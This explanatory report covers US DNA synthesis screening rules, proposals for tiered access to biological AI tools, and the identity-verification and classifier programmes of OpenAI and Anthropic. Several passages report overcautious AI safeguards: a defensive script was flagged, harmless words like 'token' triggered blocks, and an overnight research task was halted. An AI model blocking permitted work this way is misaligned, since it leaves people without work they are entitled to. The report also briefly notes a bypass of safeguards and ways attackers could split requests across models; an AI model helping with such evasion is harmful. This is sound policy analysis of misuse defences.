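On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 framework for screening DNA and RNA orders, which relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* lists suppliers' duties, including know-your-customer checks, reporting flagged orders to federal authorities, and keeping records for at least eight years. Suppliers must use NIST-verified screening for every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA. NIST will also test suppliers and screeners with simulated attacks.

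A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. This gives universities a reason to supervise purchases. AI developers could borrow the idea, since a university's reference is more credible if the university could lose its own access when the person it vouched for misuses the model.

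The policy's main weakness is that it does not cover privately funded buyers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that rules covering all relevant federal funding would help spread screening across the market. NTI is less confident, because suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. NTI's argument seems stronger for malicious buyers, the case that matters most, because they can choose one of those suppliers.

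*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further reservations from experts who broadly welcome the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that pieces below the minimum length go unscreened and that a buyer could divide an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules apply only to new synthesizers, not the many already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts whether NIST will have enough money for the work. Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* recommends a central screening system to detect divided orders, which no supplier can see alone. AI developers face a similar difficulty when someone spreads a project across several models.

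Two bills in Congress could extend screening to private buyers, and NTI wants lawmakers to merge them. Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of American DNA synthesis companies have signed an open letter in favour of it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). In Europe, the Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law (ARI, 2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the UK and New Zealand and argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening anyway to keep their access to the American market.

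### Which attackers each check hinders

A developer that knows which attackers worry it most can choose its checks accordingly:

| Check | Attackers it hinders | Attackers it barely affects |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed phone or payment card | Someone opening accounts in bulk | Anyone who needs only one account |
| Identity document with live selfie | People afraid to give their names; banned users trying to return | A first-time offender with a genuine passport; a skilled forger |
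| Hardware security key | A thief with a stolen password | An account holder who misuses the account or lends the key |
| Business registration | Someone who invents a company name | Someone who registers a company for the purpose |
| Institutional reference | A novice with no laboratory or employer in the field | An insider; a state programme that vouches for its own staff |
| Review of a named project | A qualified person with no credible reason for the request | A researcher who uses a real project as cover |
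| Background screening | People with relevant convictions | Anyone with a clean record |

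## Published proposals for tiered access to biological AI

Several published proposals sort access to biological AI into tiers and require stronger proof for the higher ones. They differ in whether they sort specialised tools, users' institutions, a chatbot's answers, or training data.

Most of this work concerns biological AI tools, such as AlphaFold3. These models are trained on biological data, like DNA sequences, to make predictions or designs. Unlike ChatGPT or Claude, they have few users outside the life sciences.

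### The NTI framework

In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) set out a scheme for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation. The developer gives its tool one of four risk levels and decides how to provide it. Users might download the full model, including its code, training data and weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Or they might send requests through an application programming interface (API) to a model that stays on the host's computers. The risk level and the type of access together determine the check:

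| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or DNA sequences, not tested in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a virus commonly used in gene therapy | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
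| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and tested with new experimental data | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

The developer would identify a legitimate user by automatically checking an email address or phone number and confirming an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. If the user also needs a reason for access, the developer would hold a phone or video call or check a government ID, then look for signs that the user belongs to the scientific community, such as publications. For a specific project, the developer would check the plans against grant documents or ask someone else at the institution.

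At every level above 1, API users face a check one step lighter than people who download the model. An API host can monitor use and keep the safeguards in place. Someone with the full model can remove its safeguards and share copies that the developer can't recall. Google DeepMind already divides access to AlphaFold3 this way. Anyone can use a hosted version, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights.

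A student who wants to use the general sequence model at level 2 can do so through an API without any check. To download it, she must register with her university email address, and the licence allows her to share it only with other identifiable, legitimate users.

A vaccine researcher who wants the level 4 model faces much stricter checks. For API access, she shows her passport or joins a video call, points to her publications and explains why she needs the model. To download it, she also has to document a specific project, and the developer may call a colleague to confirm it. She then agrees not to share the model. Many DNA suppliers apply even stricter checks to risky orders, often requiring a biosafety officer's signature. The difference may be justified because a digital design must still be made into a physical pathogen.

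The scheme depends heavily on the risk level, which the developer assigns. Carter and Butchello list features that should raise it, including new experimental data, designs unlike anything in nature, and the ability to work across many organisms. But they acknowledge that the field has no established best practices for rating tools. Many of the organisations in their case studies had judged the risk ad hoc. Two developers could easily give similar tools different levels, and a malicious user would choose the tool with the lighter check.

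Academic laboratories build many of these tools but have little reason to adopt the scheme. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, points out that promotion committees reward openly released code and weights, and that a hosted service costs money to maintain for years. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms, which would help with the cost but would not change what the committees reward.

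### Know Your Scientist

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) concludes that, because it is hard to predict whether a new protein is dangerous, the host of a biological tool should rely less on judging outputs and more on knowing its users.

A researcher would apply through her university, company or institute, which would confirm her identity, role and purpose. The host would keep a list of institutions whose confirmation it accepts, with a shorter list for more dangerous models. The host would refuse anyone who is on a government sanctions list or has been convicted under biological weapons laws. An independent researcher would need an institution to sponsor her and take responsibility for her work.

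After granting access, the host would screen the model's outputs for similarity to known pathogens and harmful functions, and compare any match with the researcher's declared purpose. Someone developing influenza vaccines has good reason to generate sequences that resemble viral proteins, so a reviewer would let the work continue. The same sequences from someone who had applied to study mitochondria would lead to a closer review. The host would also watch for patterns that build up over time. A person would review each case before the host suspended anyone.

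The declared purpose can make a flag far more informative. Suppose 60% of genuine influenza researchers generate virus-like sequences, but only 1% of genuine mitochondria researchers do, and 60% of malicious users do whatever purpose they declare. A flag for such sequences then leaves the odds of misuse unchanged for someone who declared influenza research, but multiplies them by 60 for someone who declared mitochondrial research. A careful attacker would therefore claim to work on influenza, so the method depends on the institution to verify the claim.

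The penalty for misuse would be loss of access. An institution that repeatedly vouched for problematic users could lose access for all its researchers. Hosts would share lists of excluded people and institutions so that a banned user could not move to another platform.

### How well does the banking analogy hold?

Feldman and colleagues base their design on anti-money-laundering rules, which combine know-your-customer checks with a duty to report suspicious transactions to the authorities. They call this "a proven model" and point out that payment systems process huge volumes despite the checks. This is good evidence that banks can check customers without halting payments, but it does not show that the checks prevent much crime.

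The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze much less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, probably around 0.2%. Europol reported in 2017 that only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports in the EU led to further investigation. Both figures are old, and neither accounts for criminals whom the rules deterred or forced into more expensive methods. Still, they suggest that a monitoring system can produce many reports and miss most of what it is meant to detect.

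Banks also have more support than AI hosts would. A bank sends its reports to a government unit that can combine them with other banks' reports and pass them to the police. Under the voluntary version of Know Your Scientist, hosts that compete for customers would have to investigate suspicious users and share the results on their own initiative.

The US programme for controlling dangerous pathogens and toxins, which Feldman and colleagues also describe, seems a closer precedent. The government decides which agents to control, and each laboratory manages daily access. The employer does much of the vetting, as in Know Your Scientist, but the FBI also screens each person. Feldman and colleagues suggest adding federal vetting for the riskiest AI models, though they consider it the hardest part to implement. They concede that a state could set up a front institution to vouch for its own people,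 and federal vetting could help with that too.

### Access controls for a general-purpose model

Wybitul proposes asking for a credential only when an answer falls into a restricted category. Vetting every user's institution makes little sense for a chatbot that also helps people with recipes and tax returns.

Experts would define the categories by dividing a broad subject into smaller pieces of knowledge. For each piece, they would estimate how often people use it for harmless and for harmful purposes, assign it a risk level and choose the credential required to access it. As evidence that this can work, Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists precursors as well as the weapons themselves. The system would by default refuse anyone without the right credential, so an attacker who split a harmful question into innocent-looking parts would need the right credential for every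 restricted part.

Wybitul presents this as a high-level proposal and leaves several parts unproved. The system has to recognise the risk categories, and Wybitul considers three ways to do it. One is to train separate models for users with different permissions, but a developer might have to maintain dozens of them. Another is to adapt existing safety classifiers, but Wybitul knew of no test of whether they could sort answers into risk categories.

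The third way is to keep restricted knowledge in separate modules of one model. For example, whenever the model needed its virology module, the module would switch on and trigger a check of the user's credentials. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge stored in it. This defence is appealing but entirely theoretical.

Some dangerous knowledge may also be impossible to divide usefully, because every piece of it is essential to harmless work. A biosafety certificate shows that someone has trained to handle pathogens safely, but not that they need the information they request. A computational biologist who studies viral proteins may not have a certificate because they never work in a laboratory, while a laboratory technician may have one but no reason to ask the question. Wybitul also assumes that developers can make verification strict enough to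 deter nearly all attackers, but does not test this.

### Restricting data instead of models

In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) propose that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. Their article appeared in *Science*. A related paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs):

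| Level | Data that could teach a model about | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is most of biology | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Properties such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity and a hardware key |
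| BDL-3 | Properties such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the specific use, in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | Variants with enhanced properties, from virus families that could cause human pandemics | Pre-screening, in a secure environment |

In a secure environment, researchers send their code to the data instead of downloading the data, and the operator checks what comes out. If someone trains a model there on highly hazardous data, the raw weights stay inside. Health researchers in England already use patient records in a similar way, but not to train large AI models.

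Controls on data limit which models people can build, while controls on use limit what each person can get from an existing model. Data controls affect only the few people who train biological models. They can also limit what people do with open models, whose users nobody can check. However, they cannot respond to a suspicious request, and they do little about a chatbot that explains methods from published papers.

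The developers of ESM3, which designs proteins, and Evo 2, which works with DNA sequences, left viral data out of training, and both models did worse on virus-related tasks. But when researchers trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting such sequences. Leaving data out of an open model's training therefore gives lasting protection only if the missing data are hard to obtain.

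The proposal therefore covers only newly created data. Yassif, writing for NTI, thinks withdrawing data that are already public is probably futile, but expects that most of the data needed for future biological models do not exist yet. If so, controls could still make a large difference. The main scientific uncertainty is whether the levels restrict the right data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the most dangerous capabilities require experimental data on what a virus does, but note that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from sequences, the levels would need revising.

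Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would apply to all scientists, not only those with government grants. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal. They propose the deadline because US government committees can take months to consider requests for human genetic data. The controls would lapse for any pathogen causing a major outbreak.

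### Which proposals depend on signals?

| Proposal | What triggers a check | Who vouches | Who watches afterwards | Who can revoke access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTI framework | A request for a tool above the unrestricted tier | The user's institution or scientific group | The host, if the user has API access | The host, but not for a downloaded model |
| Know Your Scientist | An application, and later any flagged output or behaviour | The user's institution | The host | The host, for one person or a whole institution |
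| Access controls | An answer in a restricted category | Whoever issued the ID or certificate | The developer | The developer |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | A request for data at BDL-1 or above | Accreditation and approval bodies | The data provider or secure environment | Probably the same operator, under the access agreement |

Wybitul's design is the closest to step-up verification because it is the only one that doesn't require proof until there is a signal. But the developer still sets the credential for each category in advance. A user with a worrying history would therefore need the same certificate for the same answer as a user with a spotless one, whereas a bank would treat them differently.

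The NTI framework and the data levels set the tier before anyone applies, based on the tool or the data. Both add some monitoring. For example, Carter and Butchello suggest that API hosts could verify high-volume users again, which would be a true step-up check. Know Your Scientist also begins with a fixed check, but its later reviews depend on signals. In most of those reviews, a person examines the account, and the user is not automatically asked for more proof.

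Fixed tiers make sense for a specialised tool. Everyone who applies to use a model of dangerous pathogens is interested in dangerous pathogens, so a developer can learn little about who is malicious from the subject of a request. Few users of a general-purpose chatbot ever ask about dangerous pathogens, so most would never face a check triggered by such requests. None of the four proposals gives a tested threshold or error rate, so a developer could not use them to calculate how many users it would ask to verify their identity.

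### What the law requires

As of December 2026, no US federal or EU law in force requires developers to verify users' identities before giving them access to a model's biological capabilities. The UK appears to have no such rule either.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reports that Congress has not enacted broad AI regulation, and that the November policy on DNA orders places duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers. The official US approach to the most capable models is voluntary. Under the White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The law firm Morgan Lewis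 (2026) notes that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models.

The US government briefly restricted access to AI models based on who the user was. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) attributes the order to reports that researchers had bypassed the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction, and by 30 June it had lifted the controls on both models, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

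Mayer Brown doubts the legal basis for the order, because the department had long treated remote access to software as outside export controls. If the government issues a similar order, a developer that has already checked passports could cut off only the users it covers. An institutional email address, which is enough for several tiers of the NTI framework, would not show a user's nationality.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including biological ones. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the code's examples of safety measures include giving access first to registered API users and widening it after successful monitoring. Registration can be a much weaker check than proof of identity. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models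 under the EU AI Act* finds that the rules leave providers considerable discretion, and that risk evaluations cover trusted access programmes less consistently than ordinary releases. A model with fewer safeguards for approved users could therefore get less scrutiny than the public version.

Lawmakers have shown more interest in checking users' ages. The GUARD Act (*S. 3062*, 2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would require AI chatbots to verify age. A committee sent it to the full Senate in May 2026. IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* explains that typing in a date of birth would not be enough. The UK's Online Safety Act already requires age checks on services that publish pornography, including AI tools that generate it. An age check can confirm that someone is an adult without establishing their name, their employer or their reason for asking about a virus.

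## How AI companies combine risk signals with identity checks

No law requires AI developers to verify their users, but OpenAI and Anthropic do so for some of their models' capabilities. Both companies admit individuals as well as institutions to their cybersecurity programmes, and have documented these programmes in more detail than their biology programmes. The cybersecurity programmes are therefore the best examples of how risk signals and identity checks work together.

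### OpenAI's cyber programme

OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex was its most capable model for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from someone who wants to repair the software or attack it. OpenAI used classifiers to look for suspicious activity and warned that some legitimate developers would be affected while it adjusted the classifiers. Security researchers who needed more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme.

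At first, OpenAI handled many suspicious requests by sending them to an older model. Vaughan, a software developer, explained in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) that Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, rerouted flagged requests to GPT-5.2. Users who suspected this could run a short test command and check the model name in the output, which suggests that the switch was easy to miss.

Other users received a notice. An engineer with 16 years of experience in server infrastructure wrote on bubbles.town about using Codex to build a script that detects malware. A banner warned of a possible cybersecurity risk and pointed to the page for Trusted Access. This follows the basic pattern of step-up verification, because a signal led to a request for proof. The warning was probably a false positive, since the script was meant for defence but resembled malware research closely enough to set off the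 classifier.

The programme later split by type of work. In the spring, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* recommended GPT-5.5 with reduced safeguards for most defenders and a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for tasks such as developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and has two tiers above standard access. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that a repair works. Daybreak Red adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and controlled research into new vulnerabilities. The tiers, as OpenAI describes them, unlock different things on different models:

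| Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older general models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except within organisations approved for Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
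| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, so the most a person working alone can normally get by verifying is fewer refusals on models below OpenAI's best. OpenAI is trying to extend this to GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, so approval has no effect until the user turns it on. Even then, the model may refuse a request that looks offensive or too ambiguous. Approved organisations may use Daybreak only for internal work and may not resell it or build it into a product for customers. If they could, OpenAI would again know which business had access but not who was using the model.

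### How OpenAI checks individuals and organisations

Persona, an identity verification company, checks the identity of individual applicants for Daybreak. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* mentions a government ID check and know-your-customer checks. These applicants must be at least 18, live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme and have an eligible paid plan.

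OpenAI also requires a physical security key. The device must hold a private key that cannot be copied to another device, and it must supply signed information about its model when the user registers it. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count. NIST has similar rules for its strongest level of login.

The resemblance may be incomplete, however. OpenAI requires two sign-in methods, but only one has to be a physical key. The other can be a passkey that works across several devices. If that passkey alone is enough to sign in, a thief who obtains it doesn't need the physical key.

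OpenAI took most of the year to start requiring the stronger login. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about ChatGPT's new Advanced Account Security features* reported a deadline at the beginning of June for turning on the account protections. Biometric Update later reported that members would need a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September, and OpenAI now gives the date as 1 October for existing users.

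OpenAI treats identity verification and login security as separate conditions for access. It can suspend a user's access when her security setup no longer qualifies, even if she remains verified. To regain access, she has to fix the setup and then prove her identity again. This is sensible, because somebody else might have got into the account while its protection was weaker. A user who has lost every sign-in method can recover the account with a saved recovery key, but must wait 48 hours. Support staff cannot shorten the process, so a thief cannot talk them into handing over the account.

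OpenAI uses a different process for organisations, asking about their cybersecurity capabilities, their planned work and the workspace they will use. An administrator then chooses which employees get access. OpenAI may never see an employee's passport, so it relies on the organisation to know its own staff and to remove access for those who leave.

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework, and further requires that requests to the model come from network addresses the organisation has registered. A thief with a stolen credential would therefore also need to send requests through the organisation's network.

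### Can a flagged user verify and continue?

When a card payment triggers an identity challenge, a buyer who enters the correct code can complete that same payment. The closest equivalent for an AI model would be a blocked request that goes through once the user has proved who she is.

OpenAI describes a different arrangement for GPT-5.6, in which a suspicious request in cybersecurity or biology goes through an additional automated check while the user waits. If the response is safe, it continues; otherwise, the user sees a notice that the content can't be shown. During the wait, the user may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. The user chooses whether to switch, unlike in the earlier rerouting.

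An account with many recent flags can face these checks on every request to the stronger models, including requests that have nothing to do with biology or security. The checks stop after a quiet period, and new risky activity extends them. Complaining about a response does not lift them. OpenAI does not ask for identification at any of these steps, so users cannot end the checks by proving who they are.

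OpenAI responds more harshly to businesses that use its specialist cyber models through the API. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, it can suspend their access to the model for seven days if suspicious traffic exceeds a threshold. If the business labels each user's traffic, OpenAI can suspend the individual user instead, after human review and warnings. An organisation that wants access back sooner has to contact support.

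OpenAI directs flagged users to Trusted Access, but they must apply for it separately, and OpenAI doesn't promise that approval will clear the checks on their accounts. For example, a freelance security tester whose request to GPT-6 Sol is blocked needs a paid plan, a successful identity check, and a security key, which may take days to arrive. OpenAI then reviews her application, with no stated deadline. If it approves her, she turns on Daybreak and resends the request, but by then the temporary checks on her account may have expired. If the blocked request was to GPT-6.2 Astra, verification would not help her, because that model requires Daybreak Red.

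A flagged user can regain some access by verifying, so this system is the closest match to step-up verification among those described here. But the status she gains is lasting, takes effect after a delay, and applies only to some models.

Several users have reported that they could not complete even this process. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a Codex user wrote that he was flagged after about two months of normal use. The verification page rejected him, and he wrote that support could neither explain nor override the result. He cancelled his subscription. *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* (2026) describes another user, whose access OpenAI removed in July when his paid plan lapsed. He bought a new plan but got stuck in repeated verification attempts.

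OpenAI has acknowledged a technical problem in its verification process. After correcting it, the company removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts, apologised and invited the users to reapply. One user reported in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that he lost access on 19 August and was then told that his account was ineligible or his identity could not be verified.

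Forum posts cannot show how often verification fails, since people whose verification works have little reason to write. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that ordinary programming words such as "token", "sync" or "scan" could trigger the classifier, that the flag persisted in later, unrelated sessions, and that flagged accounts sometimes could not pass verification. This pattern would be more serious if it is common. The failed verifications may have been a software fault, or they may have been deliberate, as when a bank declines a payment that looks too risky instead of asking the customer to confirm their identity. OpenAI won't disclose why a verification failed, which makes it harder for attackers to learn what to change but also prevents wrongly flagged users from telling which explanation applies.

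### Identity checks on Claude

Anthropic can ask a Claude user to verify her identity even if she hasn't applied for anything. It says it may do this when a user tries to reach certain capabilities, during routine platform integrity checks, or for other safety or compliance reasons. The user photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept copies or digital documents. Like OpenAI, it uses Persona for these checks. Users can appeal if Anthropic bans their accounts.

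As described, Anthropic's check resembles a payment challenge more than OpenAI's arrangement does, because Anthropic decides when to ask and the user can finish in minutes. But Anthropic doesn't disclose which capabilities are covered or which signals prompt a check, so it is unclear whether a flagged question about a virus could lead to a request for a passport, or whether passing the check would change Claude's answer. The fallback for flagged biology requests on Fable models runs separately and doesn't let the user verify their identity.

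Anthropic may have good reason to keep its risk signals secret, since an attacker who knew them could avoid them. Publishing which capabilities require an identity check would be less risky. European banks, for example, follow public rules on which payments require strong authentication but keep their risk models private.

### Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity

Users can apply to the Cyber Verification Program if Claude's classifiers interrupt their security work. In October 2026, Anthropic reorganised the program into three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic uses a single application to place each organisation in the highest tier it qualifies for. Individuals can get only Defense Access, and they need a paid plan.

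Applicants describe their security work, give details that Anthropic uses to verify the person and the organisation, and confirm that they have the security controls for their tier. Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days. The Mythos model becomes available on other companies' cloud platforms about five business days after approval, so an applicant using one of those platforms might wait 12 business days after a block.

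By 15 December 2026, Defense Access users must also adopt a login method that resists phishing and stop using API keys, which are strings of characters that let a program use an account. Until then, Anthropic makes these keys expire after seven days, because anyone who copies one can use it.

Some of Anthropic's reasons for refusing an organisation are not about identity or legitimacy. It also considers the risk that an applicant will pass the capabilities on or that someone will compel it to give access. Anthropic could therefore refuse an honest company because of the government it operates under. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. For Specialized Access, it reviews every organisation in depth together with the US government.

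A state can order a real employee of a legitimate company to hand over a login, and all the identity documents will still be valid. Anthropic responds by judging the applicant's surroundings, which is reasonable but hard on researchers who did not choose those surroundings.

Approved organisations may use the model on their own code and systems. Their staff need separate approval to use it on behalf of a customer, which requires a named company officer to sign off on six security commitments. The customer may receive a report or repaired code but may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic is not yet reviewing applications for products that customers would operate themselves.

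### Data retention and monitoring

To monitor approved users, a developer needs to see what they do, but some businesses refuse to let a supplier store their data. Many of these businesses have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses.

Anthropic requires data retention for the Cyber Verification Program and, by default, human review of automated safety flags. Organisations that already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can keep it for now. Later, eligible organisations will be able to store the data in cloud systems they control.

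OpenAI, by contrast, treats data retention as separate from Daybreak, but its cyber safeguards can also block individual API requests from customers with zero retention, sometimes partway through a response. A developer that cannot review weeks of past activity has to rely more on the current request, which gives it less information. A hospital or defence contractor with strict privacy rules may therefore get more false positives than a customer that lets OpenAI keep its data.

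### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

In early September 2026, R&D World described Anthropic's biology programme as invitation-only, limited to selected US organisations, and developed in partnership with the US government. Anthropic says researchers can now apply, and vetted life scientists can use Claude Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing the Life Sciences Verification Program*, describes two types of grant, Standard Use for ordinary professional research and High-risk Use for more sensitive work. Applicants declare how they intend to use the model, and holders must renew their grants after a fixed period. Anthropic retains data for 30 days and monitors whether the use still fits the declared purpose. If it doesn't, Anthropic can alert the administrator at the researcher's institution.

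Renewal addresses outdated references, so a researcher who has changed jobs should lose access at the next renewal at the latest. The user's declared purpose provides context for each flag, as in the Know Your Scientist proposal.

The alert is the most original part. It is a step-up check in which a signal prompts the developer to ask someone other than the user. That person may know things that no passport or classifier can reveal, such as whether the laboratory has started a new project.

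Suppose an institution has 1,000 approved researchers, one of whom is misusing the model. In a given month, that researcher and 20 others, who have innocent reasons, trigger alerts by departing from their declared purpose. Only one alert in 21 concerns misuse, which is far too few to justify suspending everyone flagged. But an administrator could probably clear most of the 20 with a short conversation. The developer would spare them a new application and learn more than it could from another document.

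The method depends on an administrator who is independent and pays attention. In a small company, the administrator may be the researcher's business partner or the researcher himself. If a state runs the institution as a front for weapons work, the people responsible learn from the alert that Anthropic has noticed. An administrator who receives many false alarms may start approving alerts without asking anyone.

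Thirty days of data is a short record for some biological work. In the earlier example of an eight-week harmful project, an investigator who opened the case on the last day would have no data from the first 26 days, unless Anthropic had kept flagged material for longer. This makes it more important to detect a change of purpose early.

*Expanding support for scientists* describes a Claude plan that Anthropic offers to academic and nonprofit laboratories. The principal investigator, who leads the laboratory, completes a verification form and then adds the other members. This process would be a weak basis for granting access to dangerous capabilities, because Anthropic would verify only one person and rely on that person to vouch for the rest.

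### OpenAI's biology programmes

OpenAI relies on institutions even more in biology than in cybersecurity. Its special access programme for life science research is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI looks at their biosafety and security controls, among other things, before it gives them a less restricted version of its services.

Researchers can also apply under the conditions on identity, affiliation and purpose described earlier. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Biology Research* also requires applicants to be willing to supply further documents or explanations. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Life Sciences* sets the same conditions. The stated aim is to separate credible, well-governed users from people with no legitimate scientific need, so OpenAI evaluates the organisation as much as the applicant.

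OpenAI also offers approved organisations GPT-Rosalind, a model designed for life science research, and has a counterpart for biodefence work called Rosalind Biodefense. Access to each model requires an application, so the check comes before the user has asked anything.

A flagged biology request can lead a user to an application for Trusted Access. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a forum post, describes how its author left Codex working overnight on a research task before a deadline. Codex stopped and displayed a notice that eligible researchers could apply for Trusted Access. When he asked for whatever part of the response was permitted, he received the same notice. An identity check that took minutes might have saved the night's work if he had been awake to complete it, but an institutional application could not have.

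A card buyer is usually present at the checkout to complete an identity check, but an AI agent may work for hours while its user is asleep. A developer could verify users before a long task begins, or let the agent continue with the parts of the task that didn't trigger the check.

Independent biologists have fewer options than independent security researchers. A cybersecurity freelancer can apply for Daybreak Blue with a passport and a security key. OpenAI limits biology access to eligible researchers at approved organisations, so a biologist without an institution cannot get access by proving her identity. The stricter rule is reasonable given the limits of identity checks, but it also excludes some people whose work is harmless.

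### Google DeepMind and a comparison

Google DeepMind's best-documented arrangement is the rule, described earlier, that only people with a noncommercial affiliation may download AlphaFold3's weights. Google DeepMind applies this rule before a user does anything suspicious, and it can't monitor how people use the weights on their own computers.

| System | What starts the check | Proof | What the user gains | Monitoring and loss of access |
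|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's additional safety checks | A suspicious request, or many recent ones | None | The response, if the check finds it safe | Automated; extra checks on the account end after a quiet period |
| Daybreak Blue for individuals | An application, sometimes after a flag | Identity document, physical security key, paid plan | Fewer refusals on some models | Access ends if the plan or login no longer qualifies |
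| Daybreak Red | An organisation's application | Review of the organisation and its planned work | Fewer refusals on the best models; specialist cyber models | Suspicious API traffic can lead to temporary suspension |
| Identity check on Claude | Certain capabilities, platform integrity, safety or compliance | Identity document, sometimes a live selfie | Continued use; any further gain is undisclosed | Anthropic can ban the account; users can appeal |
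| Cyber Verification Program | An application | Identity, description of the work, security controls | Fewer blocks and access to Mythos | Retained data and human review; Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a grant |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | An application, then any departure from the declared purpose | Identity, institution and declared purpose | Advanced biology capabilities, including on Mythos 5.2 | 30-day retention; alerts to the administrator; periodic renewal |
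| OpenAI's biology programmes | An application, sometimes after a flag | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, research purpose | Less restricted models for approved work | OpenAI monitors use and can restrict or suspend accounts |
| AlphaFold3 weights | A request to download | Noncommercial affiliation | The model itself | None in practice after the download |

Only two systems in the table, OpenAI's additional checks and Anthropic's identity check, can interrupt an ordinary user because of a risk signal. OpenAI's checks do not ask the user for proof of identity. Anthropic's does, but the public cannot tell which requests trigger it. The Life Sciences Verification Program also responds to signals, but only for people it has already approved. Google DeepMind checks people who want AlphaFold3's weights once, before the download, and does not monitor them afterwards. The other systems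 require users to apply for access and also monitor them, though a flag can prompt a user to apply.

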